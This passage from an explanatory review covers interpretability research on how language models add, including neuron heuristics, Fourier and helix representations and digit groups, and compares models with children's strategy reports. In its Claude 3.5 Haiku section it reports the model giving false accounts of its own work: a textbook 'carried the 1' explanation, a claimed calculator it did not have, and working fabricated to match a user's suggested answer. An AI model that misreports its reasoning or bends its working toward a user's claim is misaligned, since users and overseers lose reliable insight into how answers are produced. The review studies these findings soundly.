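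The second experiment removed several heuristics at once. The researchers first identified the heuristics that each problem fit. For example, 226 − 68 fits "the first number is even" and "the result lies between 150 and 180". They then switched off the neurons that best matched those heuristics. This reduced accuracy much more than switching off the same number of neurons for heuristics that the problem did not fit. The researchers could therefore use the numbers in a problem and its answer to predict which neurons the model needed to solve it.

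The results were similar in the other three models and at earlier checkpoints of Pythia. The effect was stronger in Llama3-70B than in Pythia or GPT-J.

These experiments are strong evidence that the neurons help produce the answers, but they don't rule out a more orderly calculation. Switching the neurons off would do the same damage if a model worked out the answer step by step and then used them to output it. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) suggests, based on a small analysis of neurons in Llama 3 8B, that the heuristics may be parts of circuits that each handle one digit position.

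The experiments also don't show what one heuristic could do alone, because the researchers removed heuristics from a working model and never left just one in place. A single heuristic probably couldn't produce an exact answer, since a rule such as "the result lies between 150 and 180" favours 31 answers.

### Why some answers are wrong

Llama3-8B gets some arithmetic problems wrong, whereas an algorithm carried out without mistakes would get them all right. Nikankin and colleagues considered two explanations for these errors. Too few heuristics might apply to a problem, or enough might apply but contribute too little to the correct answer.

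The researchers compared 50 problems that the model got right with 50 that it got wrong. The problems it got wrong had more matching neurons on average, so a shortage of heuristics doesn't explain the errors. But those neurons' total contribution to the logit of the right answer was slightly lower. Some neurons may have failed to activate when they should have, or raised the right answer's logit only slightly.

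This explanation is incomplete. The average difference was small, and the researchers measured only the support for the right answer. A model makes a mistake when a wrong answer gets a higher logit than the right one, so support for wrong answers matters just as much. If the neurons that fit 226 − 68 raised the logit of 168 more than usual, the model could get the problem wrong even with normal support for the right answer, 158.

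### Numbers as single tokens

The heuristics may also depend on how the model receives numbers. Column addition requires a person to split each number into digits, but Llama3-8B receives 226 as a single token. Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge that a model with a separate token for each digit might work differently.

The study also provides little evidence about carrying, the step that connects the columns in column addition. Many of its problems involve carrying or borrowing, including 226 − 68, but none of the five types of heuristic is specifically about carrying.

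In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, Dalton (2026) looked for carries in Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, a model that writes out its working, using additions with two, four and six digits. Probes could detect from the model's activations whether a column had received a carry. But when Dalton tried to change a carry by altering those activations, the model rarely gave the answer that the changed carry should have produced. One method worked on 8 of 64 pairs of problems in the final version of the model and on 1 of 64 in an earlier version, and the other method never worked.

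The model may therefore contain information about carries without using it the way a person would. But Dalton points out that the interventions could also have failed because they targeted the wrong place or because the information is spread over many parts of the model.

### The same neurons in symbols, words and code

Nikankin and colleagues wrote all their problems in symbols. In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) tested whether models use the same neurons when a problem is written as a story or as Python code instead. They studied Llama-3-8B and the smaller Llama-3.2-3B and Llama-3.2-1B.

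The format of a problem can greatly affect accuracy. Llama-3.2-1B got 21% of 2,520 multiplications right when they were written in symbols, 48% when they were written as word problems and 73% when they were written as code. On the same multiplications, Llama-3-8B got 75%, 65% and 97% right, respectively.

Naganna and colleagues ranked the neurons in the second half of Llama-3-8B by their effect on the answer in each of the three formats, then looked for neurons that ranked highly in all of them. The overlap was greatest among the top 50 to 100 neurons in each layer.

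These shared neurons also accounted for much of the model's arithmetic performance. When the researchers replaced the activations of all the other neurons in those layers with their averages, the model kept nearly all of its faithfulness on addition and subtraction, provided the shared neurons came from a long enough list (the top 100 to 500 per layer). Multiplication and division needed more neurons. Faithfulness fell quickly when the researchers replaced only the shared neurons' activations, but doing the same to an equal number of random neurons had little effect.

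They then tried to correct the model's mistakes. They took calculations that it got right in one format and wrong in another, and copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful attempt into the failed one. Copying activations from code or word problems into symbolic problems corrected more than 97% of the failed additions and subtractions, and 80–85% of the failed multiplications. Copying the activations of random neurons corrected almost none.

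The researchers conclude that the model fails in one format because the same neurons activate differently, not because it uses a different circuit. The result is stronger evidence that the circuit is shared than that the different activations cause the failure. The shared neurons raise the logit of the answer, so copying their activations from a successful attempt probably copies the answer too. This shows that the later layers process those activations the same way in both formats, but not what went wrong in the failed attempt. The original problem could lie earlier, for example in how the model extracts the numbers from a story.

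It is also less clear that each neuron plays the same role in every format. The researchers labelled the shared neurons with the types from the original study, and a neuron could have several labels. On average, only 31% of the labelled neurons in Llama-3-8B had exactly the same labels in all three formats. Agreement was highest for addition, at 54%, where random labelling would give about 5%. Exact agreement is a demanding test, though, and most neurons kept at least some of their labels. The average overlap between a neuron's labels in two formats was 0.75, where 1 would mean identical labels.

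Many of the shared neurons appear to have had no label. The researchers list 784 shared neurons for addition, 594 of them labeled, and 768 for division, 424 of them labeled. So there is good evidence that Llama models use many of the same neurons for symbols, words and code, but the descriptions of what those neurons do are much less complete.

### Comparing 110 cm with 1.2 m

Models may also use heuristics for numerical tasks other than calculation. In *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026) asked models questions such as "Which is larger, 110 cm or 1.2 m?" A person would usually convert both lengths to the same unit first. A model could instead rely on which number is larger and which unit is larger. These cues conflict here, because 110 is larger than 1.2 but a metre is longer than a centimetre.

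Sasaki and colleagues tested three sizes of Qwen3 and two of Olmo 3 on comparisons of lengths and masses in metric and imperial units. The models did well when one quantity was much larger than the other, and worse when the two were close. A model that converted the units slightly inaccurately would also do worse on close comparisons, so this pattern alone doesn't show that the models use cues.

The researchers therefore tried to predict how strongly a model would prefer one answer over the other. For metric lengths in Qwen3-4B-Base, the true ratio between the two lengths explained 69% of the variance in the model's preferences. Two cues alone, which number was larger and which unit was larger, explained 82%. When one length was at most about 1.6 times the other, the true ratio explained 2% and the two cues explained 76%.

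The 2% is less striking than it looks because the true difference hardly varies among such close comparisons, so it can't explain much. The 76% is better evidence. When two quantities are nearly equal but have different units, the larger number always comes with the smaller unit, so the cues can predict the model's preference only if the model consistently favours one cue. That will give the wrong answer on some of these questions.

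The researchers also identified the parts of the model's activations that best matched the difference between the numbers and the difference between the units, then replaced them with the corresponding parts from other questions. This changed the model's answer as predicted more often than swapping the parts that best matched the two quantities converted to a common scale. But the conversion-based swaps also worked better than chance, so the model may also represent the converted quantities to some extent.

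This evidence for heuristics is looser than the original study's, because Sasaki and colleagues looked at cues that predict the model's answers and did not trace them to individual neurons. They also found that two cues explain much of the behaviour, whereas Nikankin and colleagues found that models use many different rules for arithmetic. In both cases, the model combines several partial indications into one answer, which can be wrong.

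### Which newer models researchers have examined

The follow-up studies extend the evidence to Llama 3.1 and 3.2, Qwen3 and Olmo 3, but only Naganna and colleagues sorted neurons into the original types again, and they used only Llama models. The Qwen3 evidence is about comparing quantities, and the Olmo 3 evidence is about comparing quantities and carrying.

It would be useful to repeat the original study on Qwen3, which mostly splits numbers into single digits. If Qwen3's neurons matched the same types of heuristic, then Llama3-8B probably doesn't have those heuristics just because it receives whole numbers as single tokens.

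All of these models have published weights, which researchers need in order to switch off individual neurons, and none is larger than Llama3-70B. The studies therefore do not show whether the largest current models also add this way.

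## Claude 3.5 Haiku adding 36 and 59, and what it says it did

Anthropic has studied addition in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model it released in October 2024. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) found that the model adds 36 and 59 by working out the rough size of the sum and its last digit separately. But when they asked it how it had got the answer, it described the column method that schools teach. Children sometimes misreport their methods too, but their reports usually agree with how long they took to answer. Haiku's account seems to come from the way people write about addition.

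### Replacing neurons with features

Single neurons are often hard to interpret because many activate for several unrelated reasons. Lindsey and colleagues therefore trained a second network to imitate the output of Haiku's MLPs using 30 million units called features. Only a small fraction of these activate on any piece of text, and many features correspond to something a person can name, such as "a number ending in 9".

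To explain an answer, the researchers run this imitation on the same prompt and calculate how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the answer. They draw the result as an attribution graph, with a node for each feature, a line for each contribution, and "error nodes" for whatever the imitation fails to reproduce. Then they remove the nodes and lines that matter little and group similar features by hand.

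An attribution graph describes the imitation, so it is only a hypothesis about Haiku itself. The researchers test it by strengthening or suppressing features inside Haiku and checking whether the answer changes as the graph predicts.

### Two paths to 95

In the graph for "36 + 59 =", one path estimates the size of the sum while the other finds its last digit:

| Stage | Rough size | Last digit |
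|---|---|---|
| Features for one number | Near 57 | Ends in 9 |
| Features for a pair of numbers | Near 36 plus near 60 | Ends in 6 plus ends in 9 |
| Features for the sum | Near 92 | Ends in 5 |

The paths then combine to give 95, the only number close to 92 that ends in 5. The labels on the left are approximate because each feature there responds to a range of numbers.

Lindsey and colleagues call the features in the middle row "lookup table" features. The feature on the right works like an entry in a memorised addition table, linking 6 and 9 to a last digit of 5. Many people have memorised the same fact, but few would combine it with a separate estimate that the sum is near 92.

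Haiku needs this middle stage because of how features work. A feature that reads directly from the two numbers adds up a contribution from each, plus a constant, and activates if the total is positive:

$$z(a, b) = f(a) + g(b) + c$$

Suppose such a feature had to detect sums of exactly 5. It would need a positive total for 1 + 4 and for 2 + 3. But whatever *f* and *g* are,

$$z(1, 4) + z(2, 3) = z(1, 3) + z(2, 4)$$

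If both terms on the left are positive, at least one on the right must be too, so the feature would also activate on 1 + 3 or 2 + 4. It can't detect a sum of 5 in one step without mistakes. With an extra stage, one feature can detect 1 + 4 and another 2 + 3, and either can activate a later feature for 5.

Haiku's heuristics therefore build on one another, as Nikankin and colleagues suspected those in Llama3-8B did. The Haiku study traces some of these connections, so "bag" is a less apt word for the heuristics.

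The features might still be a product of the imitation network. Arora and colleagues found neurons for last digits and tens digits in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct without using such a network, which offers some reassurance. Their finding shows that another model contains similar parts, but it can't confirm the details of Haiku's graph.

### Suppressing the 6

The Anthropic team tested the graph by setting groups of features to the opposite of their normal values, a stronger intervention than switching them off. Doing this to the features for "ends in 6" largely shut down the last-digit path but hardly changed the rough-size path. Haiku answered 98 with high confidence. The tens digit was still right, but the last digit was the one that 9 + 9 would give.

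Suppressing the rough-size features for the two numbers instead disrupted the estimate of the sum and left the last-digit path intact. Together, these results are good evidence that the paths are largely separate, because in a single step-by-step procedure, disrupting one part would probably disrupt the other.

When the researchers suppressed "ends in 9", Haiku answered 91. If suppressing "ends in 6" makes Haiku treat both numbers as ending in 9, then suppressing "ends in 9" should make it treat both as ending in 6 and answer 92. The researchers warn against reading too much into the exact digits.

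The researchers also hold parts of the model fixed during an intervention, so some of the effects on other features automatically match the graph. They therefore give most weight to changes in the model's final answer, such as the change from 95 to 98.

### The same feature in a journal reference

The lookup feature for numbers ending in 6 and 9 also activates on text that contains no written sum. Lindsey and colleagues found it active in a table of astronomical observations, each lasting 38 or 39 minutes. One observation began at minute 6, and Haiku had to predict the minute it ended, which was 45.

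The feature also helps Haiku predict years in academic references. The journal *Polymer* published its first volume in 1960, so adding the volume number to 1959 gives the year of publication. When Haiku reads a reference to volume 36, the feature activates and helps to produce 1995. When the researchers replaced it with the feature for two numbers ending in 9, the prediction changed to 1998.

This experiment suggests that Haiku has not simply memorised answers to typed sums. Naganna and colleagues had found that Llama models use many of the same neurons for arithmetic in symbols, word problems and code, but those prompts were all explicit requests for a calculation. Here Haiku also has to detect that addition would help, and the researchers don't know how it does so.

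Haiku can also use a sum as an intermediate step. When it completes "(4 + 5) * 3 ==" with 27, the features for 4 + 5 push it towards answering 9. But other features respond to the multiplication that follows the sum, and the two groups together activate features that use the 9 to reach 27.

### How much an attribution graph leaves out

Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs give satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they try. The examples they published are successes, and even these show only a small part of what the model does. So although the addition graph is good evidence that the two paths exist, it doesn't rule out other contributions to the answer.

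The method takes as given which positions each attention head copies information from, and doesn't explain why. This limitation probably matters less for a short sum than for other tasks, since the heads mainly have to bring two numbers to the equals sign. It could matter more for the journal references, where the model first has to work out which numbers to add.

### "Carried the 1"

The researchers asked Haiku for 36 + 59 in one word, and it answered 95. When they asked it to explain briefly how it got that answer, Haiku replied that it had added the ones to get 15, "carried the 1", and added the tens to get 9.

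The model might have used a different method in a conversation than on a bare sum, so the researchers made another graph for the 95 in this conversation. They found the same features as before.

Part of the reply is close to the truth, because Haiku did combine the 6 and the 9 to get a last digit of 5. But the graph shows no sign that it carried a 1 and then added 3, 5 and 1. The graph is incomplete, so it can't rule this out, although the features it shows are enough to explain how Haiku could reach 95 without carrying.

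Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) suggests that the mismatch arises because Haiku learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations that people had written, but had to learn to calculate internally without such a guide. These are separate skills, and nothing in ordinary training requires the explanation to match the calculation. This is plausible, but the researchers traced how Haiku produced the answer, not how it produced the explanation.

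Haiku's explanation is wrong because it claimed specific steps that it apparently didn't take. It would be unfair to expect Haiku to list its features, since a child who says "I counted 6, 7, 8" isn't describing her neurons either. A child who remembers an answer can only say that she just knew it, and Haiku could have given a similar reply.

Models can follow those steps in writing. Dalton sorted 5,598 fragments of the working that two versions of Olmo-3-7B-Instruct wrote for 101 additions of four- and six-digit numbers, and some explicitly added a carry from an earlier column. Haiku's reply thus describes a sound strategy that a model might use when it writes out its working, but Haiku did not use that strategy to produce its one-word answer.

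### Written working can be accurate or invented

Lindsey and colleagues also examined cases where Haiku wrote out its steps before giving the final answer. In one, it needed the square root of 0.64, and the graph shows that it did find the square root of 64 on the way, as it wrote in those steps.

In another case, the model needed the cosine of 23,423, which it can't calculate directly. It claimed to have used a calculator, but it had no access to one, and the graph suggests that it was guessing.

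In a third case, Haiku had to multiply this cosine by 5, and the user said they had worked out the answer by hand and got 4. Haiku wrote that the cosine was 0.8. According to the graph, it got this number by dividing the user's answer by 5. When the researchers changed the user's suggested answer, Haiku's working changed to match. When they did the same with the square root, Haiku still found that the root of 64 was 8.

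Some of Haiku's accounts of its arithmetic are right, but readers can't tell which ones from the wording alone. The working for the cosine, for example, looked like a normal calculation that happened to agree with the user.

### Children who used a shortcut before they reported it

Children can also solve a problem one way and report solving it another way. In *Conscious and unconscious strategy discoveries*, Siegler and Stern (1998) used problems such as 18 + 5 − 5 to detect this.

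Siegler describes a study that tested 39 German second graders and continued with the 31 who didn't use the shortcut in the first session. The children came once a week for eight weeks. In four of the sessions, one group received only problems where the shortcut worked, while half of the other group's problems had a different last number, as in 18 + 5 − 7.

After each problem, the researchers compared the child's explanation with her solution time. If she answered within four seconds, showed no sign of calculating and said she hadn't calculated, they recorded the shortcut. If she answered just as fast but said she had added and subtracted, they recorded an "unconscious shortcut".

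Almost 90% of the children used the shortcut unconsciously before they used it consciously. Children's solution times dropped abruptly, from an average of 12 seconds on the three problems before their first unconscious shortcut to less than three seconds on the problem where they first used it.

In the group that received only shortcut problems, 80% of the children reported the shortcut within five trials of first using it. On the three trials just before their first report, these children used it without saying so 80% of the time, compared with 9% over the whole experiment.

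The solution times are strong evidence that the children had stopped calculating, but weaker evidence that they were unaware of it. A child might have noticed the shortcut but worried that it was cheating, or assumed that the adult wanted to hear about adding and subtracting. She might have admitted to it a few problems later, once she felt sure it was allowed. Solution times can't distinguish this from a lack of awareness.

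Siegler and Araya's simulation assumes that children are unaware at first. It gives each strategy a score for how easily the child can report it:

$$\text{reportability} = \text{number of uses} \times \text{average time per use}$$

The child can describe a strategy once its score passes a threshold. If the threshold were 11, the child could report a 12-second calculation after using it once, but a three-second shortcut only after using it four times.

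Across 50 runs, the simulation used the shortcut without being able to report it on 7% of all trials, and on 60% of the three trials before it first reported the shortcut. These figures are fairly close to the children's. But Siegler and Araya built the simulation to reproduce the study's findings, so the match shows only that their explanation could work.

### Why children's reports are easier to trust

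Some children in Siegler and Jenkins's study made a similar mistake. They audibly started counting at the larger number, then said they had counted from one. Siegler doesn't say how many children did this.

In both studies, the wrong report described a method the child had used until shortly before. In Siegler and Stern's study, children usually began reporting the new method within a few problems. There is no comparable evidence that Haiku once added by carrying and then changed its method. Its reply matches how people commonly describe addition in writing, whether or not the model has ever added that way.

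Researchers also know much more about how often children correctly report their methods than about how often Haiku does. Siegler's 1987 study showed that children's reports agree well with their solution times over many problems. For Haiku there is one sum and one explanation, which is enough to show that a model can misreport its arithmetic but not to estimate how often it does.

In a larger test, researchers could interfere with a model's calculations on many sums and ask it to explain each answer. Suppose they suppressed the features for "ends in 6", so that Haiku answered 98, and then restored them before asking for an explanation. If Haiku still described adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1, that would suggest its explanation doesn't depend on how it reached the answer. If its explanations changed to match the interference, they would deserve more trust.

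### Models that learn to report what they do

Later research on a different task suggests that a model's reports can become accurate with more training. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, trained models to make choices for 100 fictitious characters. One character might choose between washing machines based on their noise, price and three other qualities. The researchers set the importance of each quality at random and didn't tell the model, which had to learn it from examples of choices.

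In separate conversations, the researchers asked the model how much each quality mattered to the character. They then calculated the correlation between these reports and the preferences that the model's choices revealed. A correlation of 1 would mean that the reports and preferences matched perfectly.

In a Qwen3 model with 32 billion parameters, the choices became accurate long before the reports did. At an early checkpoint, the model's choices correlated at 0.82 with the preferences it was supposed to learn, but its reports correlated at only about 0.25 with its choices. By a later checkpoint, these figures had risen to 0.92 and 0.83, although the researchers had never trained the model to report preferences. Smaller Qwen3 models learned to make the choices but not to report them accurately, and two of them tended to report the opposite of what they did.

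Atkinson and colleagues think the reports improved because the model came to store the preferences in earlier layers, where the parts that produce descriptions could use them. They tested this on a 14-billion-parameter model with 40 layers, which had failed to report its preferences when they trained all its layers. When they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 layers, its reports became much more accurate.

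In this experiment, as in Siegler and Stern's, accurate behaviour came before accurate reports, but the causes may have little in common. The children needed only a few more problems before they reported the shortcut, and they may have been reluctant to mention it earlier. The model needed thousands more training steps, which changed where it stored information.

The experiment concerned preferences, so it doesn't show that Haiku or any other model can report how it adds. But it does weaken the argument from Haiku's reply that models can never describe their own methods. If the explanation about layers also applies to arithmetic, addition could be difficult for models to report on, because in Llama3-8B the neurons that produce the answer are in the second half of the model. That may be too late for the parts that produce explanations to use what those neurons compute.

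## Are the heuristics pieces of a digit-by-digit calculation?

Nikankin and colleagues classified neurons one at a time, so a neuron could look like it applies an isolated rule even if it is part of an organised calculation. Several studies suggest that this happened with addition. In some models, neurons seem to form groups that each compute one digit of the answer, or its remainder after division by a number such as 2, 5 or 10. The evidence for such groups is good in Llama models, but nobody has traced a complete algorithm from the two numbers to their sum.

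If a model follows one algorithm for every sum, it has no mixture of methods to compare with children's.

### Rough size and remainders

In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-2 XL, an older OpenAI model, extra training on sums of numbers up to 260. The model then solved 99.7% of the sums held back for testing.

They converted the output of each layer into logits to see which answers it made more likely. For "Put together 15 and 93", some layers raised the logits of all numbers near 108. Others raised the logits of numbers at regular intervals. The MLP in layer 33, for example, raised the logits of even numbers.

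A repeating pattern can be described as a wave whose period is the distance between repeats. A preference for even numbers has a period of 2, and a preference for numbers ending in 8 has a period of 10. Waves with long periods change slowly, so they indicate only roughly how large the answer is. The researchers used Fourier analysis, which breaks a pattern down into waves, and found strong short waves with periods of about 2, 2.5, 5 and 10.

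They then removed either the long waves or the short ones (with periods of about 10 or less) from the layers' outputs. The table shows the model's accuracy afterwards.

| Waves removed | From the MLPs only | From the attention heads only | From both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 36% | 99% | 6% |
| Short | 98% | 78% | 27% |

The model's mistakes also fit this division. Without long waves from the MLPs, its answers were off by 10, 50 or 100 but had the right last digit. Without short waves from the attention heads, they were off by less than 6. So this model handled the size of a sum partly separately from its last digit, much as Claude 3.5 Haiku does.

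The extra training on addition may have sharpened the split, but it probably didn't create the short waves. The researchers found similar ones in GPT-J and Microsoft's Phi-2, which they hadn't trained on sums. When they trained GPT-2 XL on sums without the usual training on text first, it developed no strong short waves. It got 94% of the answers right, and its wrong answers were often off by one.

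Nikankin and colleagues regard such features as part of a wider mechanism. Heuristics based on remainders are only one of their five types, and some of the others have no obvious period. For example, one neuron responds when the two numbers are identical. Their reply is less convincing for heuristics based on ranges, because a wave with a long period also favours a range of answers.

### Numbers on a helix

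*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) proposed that models add by a single algorithm called the Clock. The paper studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B on sums of numbers up to 99. GPT-J got 80.5% of these right, compared with 23% in the bag-of-heuristics study, which used larger numbers and a different prompt.

The algorithm resembles adding hours on a clock. Five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock, because the hour hand passes 12 and starts again. On a circle with period $T$, the number $n$ is at an angle of $360° \times n/T$, so adding two numbers means adding their angles.

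Kantamneni and Tegmark closely approximated GPT-J's vector for a number using nine quantities: the number itself and two coordinates on each of four circles.

$$n, \quad \cos\frac{2\pi n}{T}, \quad \sin\frac{2\pi n}{T} \qquad \text{for } T = 2, 5, 10, 100$$

A point that goes round a circle while moving along a line traces a helix, so the researchers call this a helical representation. To test it, they took GPT-J's vector for a number in one sum and patched it into another sum. At the best layer, this raised the logit of the first sum's answer by 8.3. A vector rebuilt from the nine quantities raised it by 7.2, and one rebuilt from nine powers of the number ($n$, $n^2$, $n^3$ and so on) raised it by 3.1.

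In their account, attention heads copy the helices of both numbers to the equals sign. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 then produce a helix for the sum, and those in layers 19 to 27 turn it into logits. About 1% of the neurons were enough for GPT-J to solve 80% of the problems. These neurons respond in regular waves as the two numbers and their sum increase, so a neuron that seems to implement a rule for even results could be part of the circle with period 2.

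The account has a gap at the step where two helices become one. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that the model uses a trigonometric identity,

$$\cos(x + y) = \cos x \cos y - \sin x \sin y$$

but they couldn't isolate this calculation in the model. A collection of heuristics might produce the same result. They also acknowledge that the Clock could be "one method of an ensemble", and the helix for the sum accounted for less of the answer in Llama3.1-8B than in the other two models.

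### How remainders single out 14

In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found circles with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100 in Llama-3.1-8B. *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, an informal account by Goodfire, an AI company involved in the research, uses the sum 6 + 8 to explain the smaller circles. The table extends this example to all six circles.

| Period | Position of 6 | Position of 8 | Position of the sum | Answers below 200 that fit |
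|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | All even numbers |
| 5 | 1 | 3 | 4 | Numbers ending in 4 or 9 |
| 10 | 6 | 8 | 4 | Numbers ending in 4 |
| 20 | 6 | 8 | 14 | 14, 34, 54 and so on |
| 50 | 6 | 8 | 14 | 14, 64, 114, 164 |
| 100 | 6 | 8 | 14 | 14, 114 |

Together, the circles with periods 2, 5 and 10 show only that the answer ends in 4. The larger circles narrow it to 14 or 114, and an estimate of the sum's size can rule out 114.

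The model would hardly need the other circles if the largest were perfectly accurate, but neighbouring numbers are only 3.6 degrees apart on it, so a slight error could turn 14 into 13 or 15. Neighbouring numbers are 36 degrees apart on the circle with period 10, and on opposite sides of the circle with period 2. Goodfire suggests that models use the small circles to make up for the imprecision of the large ones.

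A simplified calculation shows how this works. Suppose the circles with periods 2, 5, 10 and 100 each add a wave to the logits that is highest at 14, so that the score of a possible answer $n$ is

$$\text{score}(n) = \sum_{T} \cos\frac{2\pi(n - 14)}{T}$$

The right answer, 14, then scores 4.00, while 15 scores 1.12 and 16 scores 1.49. 114 also scores 4.00 because it has the same position as 14 on every circle, so the model would still need an estimate of the sum's size to rule it out. Among the other answers below 100, 4 and 24 score highest, at 3.81 each. A model that added this way should therefore mostly give wrong answers that are off by a multiple of 10. Zhou and colleagues found that 93% of GPT-J's errors were of this kind, although any model that finds the last digit separately could show the same pattern.

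In this calculation, no single circle can distinguish 14 from all the other possible answers below 200, and the final score is a sum of partial contributions. The circle account and the bag of heuristics therefore describe the last step in the same way. They differ on whether the contributions come from one method that the model repeats with different periods or from many unrelated rules.

### Using addition to work out months

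Feucht and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B questions such as "What month is six months after August?" The model seems to treat August as 8, add 6 to get 14, and then convert 14 into February. The researchers had expected it to go round a circle of twelve months.

They tested this by patching activations between the two kinds of problem. When they patched from questions about months into ordinary sums, the model gave the number they had predicted, or that number plus 100, more than 60% of the time (14 or 114 for the August question). The extra 100 makes sense if the model is using circles, because 14 and 114 are at the same position on all six. Patching from 6 + 8 into a question about months can make the model answer "February".

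In layer 18, the researchers identified 28 neurons that carry out much of this calculation, about 0.2% of the neurons in that layer's MLP. Switching them off reduced accuracy on ordinary sums from 95% to 24%, while switching off every other MLP neuron in the layer reduced it only to 86%. The model still needed its other layers to supply the numbers and turn the result into an answer.

The neurons fall into groups by period. Those that respond to every fifth sum, for example, also write to the circle with period 5. Two neurons respond to whether the sum is odd or even, and switching off just those two made the model more likely to give an answer that was off by one. This is the best evidence so far that heuristic-like neurons belong to a larger structure, because it connects what each neuron responds to with what it contributes.

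The researchers could also change the model's answers by moving its activations to new positions on the circles, but only when they enlarged the circles to ten times their natural size. So at their natural size, the circles may not fully determine the answer.

### Changing one digit of the answer

In *Modular Arithmetic*, researchers at the German Research Center for AI looked instead for separate groups of neurons that produce the units, tens and hundreds digits.

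The researchers gave each model 1,000 sums of three-digit numbers that required no carrying. To find units neurons, they compared sums with the same digits in the units column, such as 157 + 431 and 237 + 361, which both need 7 + 1. They calculated a Fisher score for each neuron, which is high when the neuron responds similarly to sums that share a units problem and differently to sums that don't. They did the same for the tens and hundreds.

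To test the groups, they swapped activations between sums. For example, 347 + 231 is 578 and 261 + 512 is 773. If they run the model on the first sum but give its units neurons the activations from the second, it should answer 573. The table shows how often a swap produced exactly the intended answer in 200 pairs of additions.

| Model | Units | Tens | Hundreds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 51% | 33% | 68.5% |
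| Llama 3 70B | 24% | 15% | 33.5% |
| Olmo 2 7B | 44% | 54% | 51.5% |

Random interference would almost never change one chosen digit to a particular value and leave the other two unchanged, so the neuron groups have some control over separate digits. But the swaps also had large unintended effects. In Llama 3 8B, swapping the units neurons lowered the probability of the original answer by an average of 79 percentage points. The intended answer gained 31 points and other combinations of the two sums' digits gained 18, so about 30 points went to other outputs.

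The groups are also very large. In Llama 3 8B, together they contain about 60% of the MLP neurons in each layer, whereas Nikankin and colleagues needed only about 1.5% per layer. The researchers tried several cut-offs for the Fisher score and reported the best one for each group, so the table shows the method's best results.

To test carrying, the researchers again started from 347 + 231, but replaced the units activations with those from 347 + 415, where 7 + 5 makes 12. If the units neurons passed on a carry, the model should answer 582. Such swaps mainly raised the probability of the answer without the carry, 572, so carrying probably happens elsewhere. This example also doesn't fit well with the idea that the model combines a last digit with a rough size, since 582 is closer to the original 578 than 572 is.

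These groups therefore provide only part of column addition. Adding on circles wouldn't require a separate carry. For example, moving 59 steps from 36 on the circle with period 100 leads to 95.

### Whether heuristic neurons belong to digit groups

The researchers suggested that heuristics are fragments of these digit groups. To explore this, they plotted the activations of the 20 highest-scoring neurons for each digit in each of ten layers of Llama 3 8B. One neuron in the units group responded to even results, and one in the hundreds group responded to results from 900 to 999. Nikankin and colleagues would classify both as heuristics, but they also make sense as parts of a calculation about one digit.

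These examples show that the idea is possible, but not that it is true of most heuristics. The researchers chose neurons especially sensitive to single digits, so they were likely to find single-digit patterns. They also didn't report how many of those neurons fitted the idea. A better test would be to start with the neurons that Nikankin and colleagues had already labelled and count how many belong to the expected digit group. Because the groups are so large, researchers would also need to work out how many matches to expect by chance.

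Some heuristics don't fit neatly into one group. A neuron that activates for results between 150 and 180 depends on both the hundreds and tens digits, and one that activates for identical numbers depends on every digit.

### Circles explain less in Gemma

Most of the evidence for circles comes from a few models that treat each number as a single token. *Beyond the Readout* (Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues, 2026) compared Llama3.1-8B with Google's Gemma4-12B-it, which writes its answers one digit at a time.

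In each model, the researchers found a small set of directions (patterns of activation) that they could swap between sums to change the answer. They then separated the directions closest to the circles from the rest. In Llama, the 11 closest directions produced about 84% of the full effect. In Gemma, the 11 closest produced about 23% and the other 11 about 7%, and the full effect appeared only when the researchers swapped all 22.

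Moving Llama's activations to a new position on the circles made the intended number its top answer 52% of the time, compared with about 5% for Gemma. Circles evidently don't explain addition in every language model, but the cause of the difference is unclear because the models differ in several ways besides how they write numbers.

### Evidence that could settle the dispute

One useful test would be whether a model can add numbers it has never seen in a sum. An algorithm for adding on circles should work for any number the model places correctly on them, while rules learned for particular numbers should fail.

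Zhou and colleagues' test sums don't provide this evidence, because they held back particular pairs of numbers at random. The model might never have seen 15 + 93, but it had seen each of those numbers in about 200 other sums. A stricter experiment would remove every sum containing 93 from the training data but keep 93 in other text, so the model could still learn where it belongs among the numbers. Even if the model then solved sums containing 93, that would not rule out all heuristics, because a rule about numbers ending in 3 would also apply to 93.

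The model uses the same neurons for months and ordinary sums, which shows that the mechanism is general. This doesn't settle the question either, because Haiku also reuses its features for sums in journal references, and those features work like entries in a lookup table.

Another test is whether the parts depend on one another. If neurons are separate heuristics, switching one off should weaken support for the answers it favours and leave the other neurons' contributions unchanged. In column addition, a wrong units digit can cause a wrong carry and then a wrong tens digit. The carrying experiment found little sign of this dependence, but an algorithm that adds on several circles at once wouldn't show it either, because each circle works separately.

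Researchers should therefore look within a single circle. Feucht and colleagues found that neurons with the same period combine like arrows, whose sum points to the right position. If one neuron points to 3 on the circle with period 10 and another points to 5 with equal strength, their sum points to 4. If a researcher switches off the neuron that points to 3, the sum should point to 5. Switching off a separate rule for numbers ending in 4 would only reduce the support for 4, without favouring any particular replacement. Testing many neurons this way could show whether they calculate a digit jointly or support answers independently.

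In Gemma, the two sets of directions achieved much more together than separately, but this doesn't establish that their effects depend on each other. Juan and colleagues counted only interventions that produced the complete new answer, so two independent contributions could each be too weak to overcome the original answer and still succeed together.

### What one algorithm would mean for the comparison with children

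If a model always adds by combining the same circles or digit groups, its heuristics are parts of one method. The model would then be most like a child who uses the min strategy on every problem, and its heuristics would be like the separate counts that make up that strategy. It would not switch between strategies as a real child does, counting on for one problem and remembering the answer to the next.

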